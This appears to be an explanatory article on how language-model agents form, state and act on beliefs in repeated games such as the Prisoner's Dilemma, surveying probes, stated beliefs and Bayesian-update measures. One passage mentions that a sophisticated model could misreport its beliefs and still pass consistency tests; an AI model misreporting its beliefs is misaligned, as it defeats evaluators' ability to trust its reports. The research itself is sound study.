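# How language-model agents fail with other agents: updating beliefs, acting on them, and looking ahead

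## Repeated games, beliefs and best responses

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. It works as an agent when other software repeatedly gives it a written description of a situation and carries out its answer as an action. Developers increasingly use LLM agents for negotiation, coordination and policymaking, where each party's result depends on what the others do. Experiments have found three recurring failures in these agents. They update their beliefs about the other parties badly, act against the beliefs they hold, and neglect the later effects of their present actions.

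Most of these experiments use small games from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on several players. In a game with two players and two moves, an experimenter can often compute the correct belief and the best move, and so can tell where an agent went wrong. Such games are much simpler than a real contract negotiation, where this is rarely possible.

### How a language model plays

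In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) wrote each game's payoffs as a few sentences of rules. They appended the record of earlier rounds and a question, sent the text to two models at once, and took each model's one-token answer as its move. They repeated this for ten rounds, adding both moves and scores to the record after each one. Later experiments follow much the same procedure.

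The model itself does not change between rounds. Its only record of earlier rounds is the prompt, so the experimenter decides how much of the history it has. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) gives its model the last ten rounds. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies the number of rounds shown from zero to 80.

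Prompts also differ in whether they let the model reason before answering. Tirapongprasert and colleagues ask for step-by-step thinking and then a final line with the move. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, ask for only a single letter in their standard prompt. The way a program reads the answers can also affect the results. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), an answer that the program cannot read after one retry counts as a defection, so formatting errors can inflate the measured defection rate.

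Feng, Dou and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* that the classic games may be in the models' training data, so good play could be recall. Akata and colleagues labelled the moves F and J for a similar reason. Tirapongprasert and colleagues never name their game, but the labels Cooperate and Defect make it fairly easy to recognise.

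All of this assumes that the agent pursues points, and experimenters mostly just instruct it to. Tirapongprasert and colleagues ask for the action that "best serves your long-run interest"; Liu and colleagues ask for long-term cumulative reward. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, tested whether models follow such instructions by assigning them a preference and having them choose between two ways to split money. When the assigned preference was equality or self-interest, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all chose consistently with it in every run. When told to be altruistic, GPT-3 chose correctly in one of 30 runs and GPT-4 in all of them. Even 2023 models, then, seem to follow the ordinary instruction to be selfish.

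### Payoffs and best responses

A payoff matrix lists what each player earns for every combination of moves. The most studied one belongs to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* recounts, Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. With the usual payoffs it looks like this, the agent's own payoff first:

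| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent rarely knows what the other player will do, so it needs a belief, which is a probability distribution over the other player's possible actions. The expected payoff of an action is its average payoff, weighted by those probabilities. The best response to a belief is the action with the highest expected payoff.

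Suppose the agent thinks the other player will cooperate with probability q. In a single round, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, which is larger for every q between 0 and 1. Defecting is therefore dominant, meaning that it is the best response whatever the other player does, so the agent can choose it without forming a belief.

Belief matters more in the stag hunt, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses as its opening example. Two hunters earn 2 each if both go for the deer, a hunter who goes for it alone earns 0, and a hunter who goes for a hare earns 1 whatever the other does. Going for the deer is the best response only if the partner is more than 50% likely to do the same.

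A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. The stag hunt has one equilibrium in which both hunters go after the deer and another in which both go after hares. The only equilibrium of the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, which gives each player a payoff of 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3. The game is therefore a social dilemma, in which each player gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate than if none do.

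Agents can fail to choose even a dominant action. In a sample prompt from Sobotka and colleagues, move B earns the agent 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on the other player's move, and move A earns 4.2 or 4.4. The game record in the same prompt shows that the agent played A in rounds 2 and 8, earning 4.2 points each time. One example can't show how often agents make this mistake, but the experiments count such cases.

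### When another round may follow

Repeating a game can change a player's best choice because the other player can react to earlier moves. Repetition matters less if both players know which round is the last. Nothing follows the final round, so defection is dominant there. Cooperating in the round before it therefore can't influence the final round, so defection is best in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that a rational player who knows the length of their ten-round games would defect throughout.

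Experimenters avoid this by giving a continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows the present one. Take an opponent who cooperates until the agent defects once and then defects forever. The agent can weight each future payoff by the chance that its round takes place:

- Steady cooperation is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − δ).
- Defecting now, and from then on, is worth 5 + δ + δ² + …, which sums to 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

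Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting, and the denominator is the drop in payoff from that round to the mutual defection that follows. With the δ of 0.99 that Liu and colleagues use, steady cooperation in this game is worth 300 and defecting now is worth 104. With the δ of 0.7 that Tirapongprasert and colleagues put in their prompt, the values are 10 and about 7.3.

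The threshold depends on how the opponent reacts. Against a player who copies the agent's last move, the agent can defect once and then go back to cooperating. It gains 2 points immediately and loses 3 in the next round, if there is one. Cooperating throughout is therefore at least as good as defecting once when 3δ ≥ 2, meaning the probability δ that the game continues is at least two thirds. At δ = 0.7, defecting once lowers the agent's expected score by only 0.1 points, which is weak grounds for calling the defection irrational.

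Tirapongprasert and colleagues tell players in the prompt that there is a 70% chance of another round each time, but the games always run for thirty rounds. If the chance really were 70%, a game would reach round 30 about once in 31,000 attempts. A careful player might well stop trusting the stated probability by round 20, and would then have more reason to cooperate with a player who reacts to its moves.

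A high continuation probability makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who always defect are still in equilibrium, since neither gains by cooperating alone. Game theory's folk theorems show that such a repeated game has many equilibria, with cooperation at any frequency. So two LLM agents that settle into mutual defection may each be responding correctly to the other, in which case the payoff they lose is due to how they reached that equilibrium.

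### Fixed opponents and copies of one model

Many experiments pair the LLM agent with a short hand-written program that follows one rule for the whole game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses thirteen such strategies in its cooperation games, so that every model faces the same opponents and no difference between models can come from an opponent adapting. Tirapongprasert and colleagues use five strategies that recur throughout the literature. The table gives the expected totals for the payoffs above at a continuation probability of 0.7.

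| Opponent type | Rule | Steady cooperation earns | Steady defection earns | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates every round | 10 | 16.7 | Defect |
| Always defect | Defects every round | 0 | 3.3 | Defect |
| Random | Cooperates half the time | 5 | 10 | Defect |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the agent's last move | 10 | 7.3 | Cooperate |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the agent defects once, then always defects | 10 | 7.3 | Cooperate, until triggered |

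Defection is the right choice against three of the five opponents. An agent that defects by default will score well against most of them without inferring anything about them, so its average score over all five can overstate how well it reasons about opponents.

The other common arrangement is self-play, in which copies of one model play each other. (In machine learning the term often refers to a way of training, but here the copies only play.) Liu and colleagues study groups of two or three copies, each with access to the record of everyone's moves. Self-play exposes spirals that a fixed program cannot produce, because each agent's move becomes evidence for the other. But researchers cannot score an agent's belief against a known opponent type, because the other player has no written rule and its behaviour depends partly on what the first agent did.

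### Revising a belief

With a fixed opponent, probability theory prescribes exactly how the agent should learn. Bayes' rule revises each hypothesis in proportion to how likely that hypothesis made the new observation. For two opponent types X and Y it reads:

P(X given the moves) = P(X) · P(moves given X) / [P(X) · P(moves given X) + P(Y) · P(moves given Y)]

Suppose an agent thinks its opponent is equally likely to be type X, which plays move A with probability 0.8, or type Y, which plays A with probability 0.3. The opponent plays A, A, B. Type X produces that sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and type Y with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. Because the starting odds are equal, the probability of X is now 0.128/(0.128 + 0.063), or 0.67. Taken one move at a time, the belief in X goes from 0.50 to 0.73, then 0.88, then back to 0.67. The B lowers the belief by more than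 the second A raised it, because B is 3.5 times as likely from Y as from X, while A is only about 2.7 times as likely from X as from Y.

The same rule applies to the five types in the table. If an agent starts with equal belief in each and sees three rounds of mutual cooperation, its belief in always defect drops to zero. The random player had a one in eight chance of cooperating three times in a row, so belief in it falls to 0.04. Belief in always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger rises to 0.32 each, and further rounds of mutual cooperation cannot distinguish between them. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a hand-written player of roughly this kind among the models' opponents, which keeps probabilities over all of these types except the random one.

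A player can tell the three cooperative types apart only by defecting, which may lower its later payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tournament program, Adaptive Pavlov, that could have identified any of nine common strategies with three well-chosen opening moves. The first of those moves was a defection, though, which ends all cooperation with grim trigger, so the designer had the program play tit-for-tat for six rounds instead. The program gave up the chance to exploit unconditional cooperators, but it won because few of them had entered.

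This complicates the scoring of LLM agents. Suppose an agent has narrowed its opponent's strategy to always cooperate or grim trigger, and the continuation probability is 0.7. Defecting from now on earns 16.7 against always cooperate and 7.3 against grim trigger, while cooperating earns 10 against both. Defection is therefore the best response when the agent's belief in always cooperate exceeds about 0.29. An agent that thinks the two strategies equally likely should defect. If the opponent turns out to be grim trigger, an experimenter who scores moves against the true type will mark that correct decision as a mistake. Tirapongprasert and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with scoring beliefs, which is that with ten visible rounds, a low probability on the true type need not be an error of inference.

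### From observation to consequence

An agent in a repeated game has to form beliefs from what it observes, choose actions based on those beliefs, and anticipate the later consequences of its actions. In Fan and colleagues' formula for the second step, a rational player picks the action that maximises its expected satisfaction given its belief. Sobotka and colleagues examine the first two steps separately and find one gap between observation and belief and another between belief and action. Separating these steps requires a measure of the model's belief, which can come from its answers, its internal activations or, as in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), a check of its answers against its actions.

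An agent can fail at any one of these steps and still do the others correctly. If the agent earns a point for matching the next move of the opponent who played A, A, B, it should play A, because the correct belief of 0.67 in type X implies a 64% chance of another A. An agent that arrives at 0.95 for X has misread the evidence, but it will still play A, so its moves won't reveal the error. An agent that arrives at 0.67 and plays B has read the evidence correctly but acted against its belief, and it scores about 0.27 points less on average than if it had played A.

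An agent may also fail to look ahead. It may correctly identify its opponent's strategy as grim trigger and predict that the opponent will cooperate this round, then choose the move that scores the most points against cooperation. Defecting earns 5 points this round instead of 3, but grim trigger then defects for the rest of the game. At a continuation probability of 0.99, defecting lowers the agent's expected total by 196 points compared with cooperating throughout.

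## What it means for a language model to hold a belief

Researchers use the word belief for three measurements of an LLM agent. The stated belief is the probability the model gives when asked. The decoded belief is the probability that a separate, simple program estimates from the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it processes the prompt. The inferred belief is the probability that best explains the model's choices. The three can differ. An agent facing the opponent who played A, A, B might state a 90% probability of type X, have a decoded belief of 70%, and bet as if the probability were 50%.

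Real models show this kind of conflict. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) had a model cross a grid of squares one step at a time. In three example failures, the model correctly reported a wall in one direction but chose that direction anyway. The grid has no other players, and neither do most tasks researchers have used to study what these measurements mean.

### Asking the model

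Asking a model what it believes is the simplest method, and it works on closed models, whose activations outsiders can't see. But the answer may have no connection to the model's choices. With people, experimenters can encourage accurate answers by paying for them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a rule that pays 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if an event happens and 1 − x² if it doesn't, where x is the stated probability. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 expects to earn $0.79 by stating 0.7 but only $0.75 by stating 0.9. An LLM can't receive the money, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could.

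The wording of the question matters too. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tests models from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families in games with hidden information. Each model states its belief after it moves, in a separate call that doesn't include the move, so it can't adjust its answer to fit what it did. The stated beliefs closed only 16% to 29% of the distance between a uniform guess and the correct belief against an equilibrium opponent. However, the belief prompt assumes an opponent who can't be exploited, while the action prompt doesn't describe the opponent, and this difference could explain some of the mismatch between belief and action.

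### Reading a belief from the activations

An LLM splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains that the model produces its next token from the vector of the last prompt token alone. Anything that affects the agent's move therefore has to reach that vector by the final layer. A probe reads the same token's vector, often at an earlier layer.

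A linear probe is about the simplest program that could do this. To tell opponent type X from type Y, it multiplies each number in the vector h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

P(type X) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Sobotka and colleagues train their probes on simulated games with random payoffs and random opponents. They give the model the record of each game, save the vector at the last prompt token, and adjust the probe's weights w and constant b until its output matches the true opponent as closely as possible. The LLM does not change. They then test the probe on games it was not trained on. In these games, decoded beliefs are usually more accurate than stated ones.

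The training labels come from the game, not the model, so a probe learns the most accurate estimate that a weighted sum can extract, whether or not the model had formed that estimate. The probe might even do the inference itself, using raw facts that the vector happens to contain. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one safeguard, a control task in which researchers assign random labels to words and test whether the probe can learn those too. If it can, its success on the real labels may be due to memorisation.

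As a different check, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor directly on the game record, without the LLM. It identified the opponent's type at close to chance, so the LLM's activations must contain some inference that a linear predictor can't extract from the record. But the predictor estimated the opponent's mix of A and B moves almost as well as the probe did, so a decoded belief about that mix may be little more than a count of the opponent's past moves.

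Probes can also learn something other than truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann retested a probe that other researchers had trained to separate true sentences from false ones. The training sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", the probe's accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. It had evidently learned something that coincided with truth in the training sentences.

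### Why decodable information may go unused

Even a reliable probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. Later layers may depend on other parts of the vector. To test whether the model uses the decoded information, researchers remove it from the activations and see whether the output changes.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested whether very small networks trained to complete strings of nested brackets use the information that probes can decode from them. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the matching bracket, which is the last one still open. Probes could decode how many brackets were open at each point, but removing that information had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking access to the matching bracket cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points,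 while blocking access to a random position lowered it by about one point. Other interventions suggest that the decoded information does help the network find the matching bracket, so the removal test may understate how much the network uses it.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example. It took an existing truth probe for Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model with 9 billion parameters, and split the model's activations into thousands of smaller features. Some features had a large weight in the probe but little apparent influence on the model's answer. Removing a set of these flipped the model's true-or-false answer in 6% of cases, compared with 13% to 27% for features that mattered to both the probe and the answer, and 1% for random features. The overlap between what can be decoded and what influences the output also seems to depend on the model. *Linear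 Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) decoded relations between concepts in all four models it tested, but in Qwen3 14B the decoded directions often had little effect on the model's words.

Sobotka and colleagues accept this point. Pushing activations along their probes' directions had only a weak effect on the models' moves, and they deliberately define an internal belief in a way that leaves open whether the model uses it. They argue that the exact mechanism matters less than it seems, because if the next layer can read an accurate estimate and the model still plays badly, the model has failed to turn available information into a good move.

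That seems right as a description of wasted information. Calling it acting against a belief is a stronger claim, because it assumes that the decoded estimate is the model's own belief and not just something a researcher could find. Evidence from stated beliefs and choices avoids this problem, since the model produces them without outside labels.

### Comparing stated beliefs with choices

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, by Yamin and colleagues, tests whether a model's stated belief could be the one that guides its choices. The researchers take many cases with known outcomes and ask the model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. Their two tests don't require access to the model's activations or assumptions about its preferences.

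One test of a model's stated belief is whether its choices reveal anything about the outcome that the statement leaves out. Suppose a model gives a 30% probability of heart disease for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses 50 of them as ill and 50 as healthy. If the 30% includes all the information about the disease that guided its decisions, the two groups should have about the same rate of disease. If 50% of the first group and 10% of the second turn out to be ill, the decisions drew on information that the stated number left out. The test compares the two groups with each other, so it works even if the 30% was inaccurate.

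A model that states random probabilities and makes random decisions would pass that test, so another test checks whether a model's choices change with its beliefs. With two possible actions, the model should diagnose disease more often when it states a higher probability of disease. A model fails if it diagnoses disease in 5% of patients at a stated probability of 0.1, 40% at 0.3 and 20% at 0.6.

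A third action makes the test harder. A model that can also defer the decision may reasonably defer most often at middling probabilities, so the share of deferrals rises and then falls as the stated probability increases. Yamin and colleagues therefore check whether any set of values assigned to the actions makes the average value rise steadily with the stated belief. In the example below, the model passes because the average rises steadily when ruling the disease out is assigned 0, deferring 0.5 and diagnosing it 1.

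| Stated probability | Rules out | Defers | Diagnoses | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0.95 |

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests exactly when its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of some near-rational agent that holds the stated belief. A near-rational agent tends to pick actions with higher expected value, with some randomness. Passing doesn't prove that the model holds the belief, because a sophisticated enough agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

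They tested models from 2025 on four single-agent clinical tasks, each with 200 cases. Two tasks used real records of heart disease and diabetes, and two used an expert's probability models of fever and crying in children. Every model failed the information test on every task. To measure how badly they failed, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the stated belief alone, then from the stated belief and the action together. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the prediction error.

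| Model | Average of four tasks | Heart disease | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 9.9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 22.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 14.6% | about 30% |

The discrepancies are small on average for the strongest models, as Yamin and colleagues conclude, but not for heart disease, where DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did worse than Llama. The estimates are also rough. The heart disease figure for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%.

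The models did better at making choices that move with their beliefs. They clearly did this in nine of the 16 combinations of model and task, and only Llama on the fever task clearly failed. The results for the other six were consistent with choices that sometimes didn't move when beliefs did, but never moved the wrong way.

A model can fail the information test even if it has a belief and isn't hiding it. A model that rounds its stated probabilities to the nearest 10% would fail, because its choices could still reflect the unrounded number. A model whose stated probability varies randomly each time someone asks would also fail.

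### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, deal with this by treating every answer as a noisy measurement of a belief that nobody observes directly. For each case they assume a single hidden number z between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, the chance of a yes depends on z as follows:

log-odds of yes = α + β × log-odds of z

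The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). Each question has its own α and β, and β must be positive, so a higher belief always makes a yes more likely. Yes and no are equally likely when the log-odds of z equals −α/β, which gives the question's decision threshold.

They put 16 prompts to each model about every case. Three ask how likely something is: as a number, in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice between ranges. The other 13 ask for decisions. One of these is a plain decision, such as whether to screen a patient, and the other 12 present four thresholds in three different ways. For instance, an agent that maximises expected points should give the same answer to all of these:

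- Act if the probability is at least one third.
- Accept a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't.
- Decide whether to act when missing a real case costs twice as much as a false alarm.

An agent with a stable belief of 25% would decline all three but accept versions with a threshold of 20%. If a model accepts the two-to-one bet on a patient but declines to screen that patient at a threshold of 5%, no single belief, combined with the instructed rule, can explain both answers.

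Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, predicting the results of social science experiments, and the party game Werewolf, in which most players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. They inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, or how often they correctly rank two cases that received different answers. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

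Highly capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. For the best models, the single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Asking a model for a probability is therefore a fairly good way to measure its belief if the model is strong, but a poor one if it is weak.

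Weaker models also responded differently to the three presentations. Their probability threshold for accepting a bet was often higher than for making an equivalent decision. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model may still have a single underlying degree of belief, which it converts to a different scale for each kind of question. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest of the nine models.

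The Werewolf results are the closest to strategic play, but the tested models did not play the game. Each read a transcript of a game between other LLMs, from the viewpoint of one player who was not a werewolf, and answered separate questions about it, so no other player reacted to its answers. Smolin and Wilder also discarded cases in which any of a model's 16 answers was unreadable, which removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

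A further experiment examined whether a belief belongs to the model in general or to a single run. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reasoned about a case five separate times and gave a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers for a given case came from differences between its pieces of reasoning. In games where agents reason before they move, an experimenter who asks for the belief in a fresh conversation may therefore get a different belief from the one behind the move. This can look like a failure to act on the belief.

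### Whether incoherent answers rule out belief

Some critics argue that LLMs don't have beliefs at all, so that there is nothing to measure. Stephen Downes, who writes a blog about learning, quotes a version of this argument which complains that models change their answers and have no stable opinion. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. A system has beliefs only if its answers and choices largely fit together.
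2. The answers and choices of LLMs don't fit together.
3. Therefore LLMs don't have beliefs.

The philosopher Donald Davidson held that coherence is a precondition for having any beliefs, as Herrmann and Levinstein note. On this view, a "belief" that fits with nothing else a language model says or does would not be a belief.

There is also evidence for the second premise. Besides finding conflicts between models' stated beliefs and their choices, Yamin and colleagues checked whether the models' probabilities agree with each other. If a model puts the risk of disease at 40% for smokers and 10% for non-smokers, and estimates that half the patients smoke, it should put the overall risk at 25%. The models were typically much further off than a simple statistical predictor, and those that did well on the tests of belief and choice did not necessarily do well on this one.

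The usual reply is that people are incoherent too. The blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) describes an exchange in which an audience member objects to the word "belief" and the speaker answers that it isn't clear people's beliefs are consistent either. If the first premise requires perfect coherence, it implies that nobody has beliefs, because people also give different answers when a question is reworded, and their probabilities often break the rules of probability.

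If belief requires only enough coherence, the second premise has to be that LLMs aren't coherent enough, and whether that is true depends on the model. Smolin and Wilder's results support the premise for weak models and count against it for strong ones. Their comparison doesn't include people, so it doesn't show whether strong models are more or less coherent than humans.

The reply defeats the argument from incoherence, but it doesn't show that LLMs have beliefs. A medical risk calculator that turned one score into 16 answers would also do well on Smolin and Wilder's test, and few people would say that it believes anything. Some philosophers hold that having beliefs just means behaving in ways that people can predict well by assuming rational beliefs. On that view, strong models seem to have beliefs, at least on questions like these. Smolin and Wilder claim only that attributing beliefs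 to the models helps predict what they do.

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan warns against casually describing models as knowing or believing things. One of his reasons is that a bare language model fundamentally only predicts sequences of words, an objection that applies even if the model is coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Predicting text could likewise require a model to represent what is true. Goldstein and Levinstein respond to a related challenge, that a system that receives only text can't understand the outside world.

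Researchers also disagree about whether to look for beliefs inside the model or in its behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein favour looking inside, since LLMs can't be paid and, they wrote in 2024, have few ways to act. They say a representation is belief-like to the extent that it is accurate and coherent, works the same way across subjects, and plays the role of a belief in producing the model's output. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, consider internal methods too fragile without thorough tests of behaviour. LLM agents now act far more than chatbots did in 2024, so the case for ignoring behaviour has weakened. Games also have known payoffs to check that behaviour against.

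Researchers can run experiments on games without settling these questions. Sobotka and colleagues set aside the philosophical sense of belief and use the word for an estimate of something hidden in the game, such as the opponent's strategy. Games also test whether a belief changes as it should when new evidence arrives, which Herrmann and Levinstein do not include in their four requirements.

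## Updating beliefs from another player's moves

In an early test of belief revision in LLM agents, Fan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play Rock-Paper-Scissors against simple programs. Each match lasted ten rounds and was repeated ten times. A win earned 2 points, a tie 1 and a loss 0, so random play earns 1 point a round on average. A player who can predict the opponent's next move can pick the move that beats it, so Fan and colleagues used the scores to measure how well each model had worked out its opponent's pattern.

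| Opponent's pattern | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same move every round | Close to random | Better than random, and improving | Correct after about three rounds |
| Cycle of two or three moves | Some sign of the cycle, but wrong moves | Some sign of the cycle, but wrong moves | Improves as the record grows |
| Copies the agent's last move, or plays the move that beats it | Poor | Poor | Slightly better, still poor |
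| Plays one move 70% of the time | Close to random | Close to random | Close to random |

The programs that react to the agent are harder to work out, because the agent has to look for the cause of their moves in its own earlier ones. The program that favours one move is much easier to beat. If it plays rock 70% of the time and paper and scissors 15% each, always playing paper earns an average of 1.55 points a round. Even playing whatever would have beaten the program's previous move earns about 1.30.

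A model can score low even after identifying the pattern. Against a program that cycled through three moves, GPT-3.5 described the cycle correctly and then concluded that the opponent followed no specific pattern. GPT-4 described the same cycle with growing confidence as the rounds went by.

### Decoded and stated beliefs in three games

Sobotka and colleagues measured beliefs directly in three open-weight models from 2024 and 2025: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They compared decoded and stated beliefs in three games.

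- In the matrix games, the agent and a fixed opponent choose between A and B for up to 30 rounds, with random payoffs. The agent has to infer how often the opponent plays A.
- In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three LLM players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The agent has to infer another player's card from the bets.
- In The Chameleon, four LLM players see a list of 16 words, and all but one of them know which word is the secret. Each player gives a one-word clue. The informed players have to infer who the uninformed one (the chameleon) is, and the chameleon has to infer the word.

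They also tested a fifth hidden quantity, the Nash equilibrium, by giving the models payoff matrices with no history. Decoded beliefs were more accurate than stated ones for four of the five quantities. Some stated beliefs were barely more accurate than always giving the most common answer, and stated beliefs about the Nash equilibrium were less accurate than that.

The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the models' stated guesses were better than those read from their activations. Sobotka and colleagues couldn't train an ordinary probe for this, so they measured how closely the activations matched the model's own representation of each candidate word. This cruder method may explain the reversal.

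The comparison also favours the probes in one respect, because the poker probes trained on about 1,300 hands in which the true cards were known, while the models answered without any practice. A probe can therefore learn how a particular LLM tends to bet when it holds a high card, which the model isn't told in its prompt. Sobotka and colleagues ran a check with a predictor that saw only the game record, but they did this for the matrix games and not for poker.

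Models' stated beliefs are poor in other card and board games too. In *Instrumenting Failure*, they were not much better than a uniform guess. The models put some probability on hidden states that equilibrium play had ruled out, and sometimes put zero probability on states that were still possible.

### Combining two inferences

An agent often has to combine several facts to identify its opponent. Sobotka and colleagues tested this by telling models that the opponent was one of two types. In the simplest version, the prompt gave each type's chance of playing A, for example 28% for one and 63% for the other, so the model only had to compare these numbers with the opponent's past moves. The larger models' beliefs about the type were more than 75% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

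In a harder version, every round is either red or blue, and each type plays differently in each colour. One sample prompt uses these probabilities of playing A:

| | Blue rounds | Red rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **First type** | 50% | 82% |
| **Second type** | 80% | 5% |

An A in a red round is about 16 times as likely from the first type as from the second. An agent that ignored the colours would lose most of this evidence. If red and blue rounds are equally common, the first type plays A 66% of the time overall and the second about 43%, so to that agent the same A would be only 1.6 times as likely from the first type.

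Accuracy in this version fell below 65%. Weak evidence probably doesn't explain the drop, since the second pair of strategies gives the agent another chance to tell the types apart. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in text before answering, were more accurate with the colours than without them. A more flexible probe showed the same drop as the linear one, so the information hadn't just moved to a form that a linear probe can't detect.

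The hardest version replaces the strategies with payoff matrices. The model has to calculate the equilibrium strategy for each matrix and then see which one fits the record. Accuracy levelled off or fell further, sometimes almost to chance. This result is harder to interpret because the sample prompt doesn't specify that the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy, and because the two equilibria can be quite similar. In that prompt, the first type would play A about 51% of the time and the second about 70%, so the second is only about 1.4 times as likely to play A.

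In round 15 of the matrix games, probes on Llama 3.1 70B's activations also learned to decode the opponent's first and most recent moves much faster than those in the middle. Order shouldn't matter against an opponent with a fixed strategy, since A, A, B is as informative as B, A, A. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this pattern by cooperating early and late and defecting in between. They didn't test this, and a move that is easier to decode doesn't necessarily influence the model's belief more.

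### Measuring each revision

An agent can be right about its opponent after ten rounds even if it revised its belief by the wrong amount in most of them. To measure the revisions, Sobotka and colleagues adapted the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure for ordinary text in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*

The coefficient uses log-odds because they turn Bayes' rule into addition. When the opponent makes a move, the log-odds of type X against type Y should change by:

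log [P(move given X) / P(move given Y)]

In the earlier example, the opponent plays A with probability 0.8 if it is type X and 0.3 if it is type Y. Each A should add log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98, to the log-odds of X, and each B should subtract 1.25. After A, A, B the total is 0.71, which corresponds to the 67% probability of X that Bayes' rule gives directly.

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation, over many games, between the actual changes in log-odds and these correct changes. It is around 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the actual changes are always proportional to the correct ones. An agent that always changes its log-odds by half as much as it should therefore also gets a coefficient of 1.

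The regression slope detects this error. It is the slope of the best-fitting line through a plot of actual changes in belief against correct ones, so it gives how much an agent's belief changes, on average, for each unit it should change. Bayes' rule implies a slope of 1. An agent with a slope of 0.5 underreacts, and one with a slope of 2 overreacts. The table shows what each would believe about type X if its changes fell exactly on the line.

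| Moves seen | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1 (Bayes) | Slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| A, A | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| A, A, B | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Neither measure tests the starting belief. An agent that begins 99% sure of the wrong type and then follows Bayes' rule exactly gets a perfect result on both.

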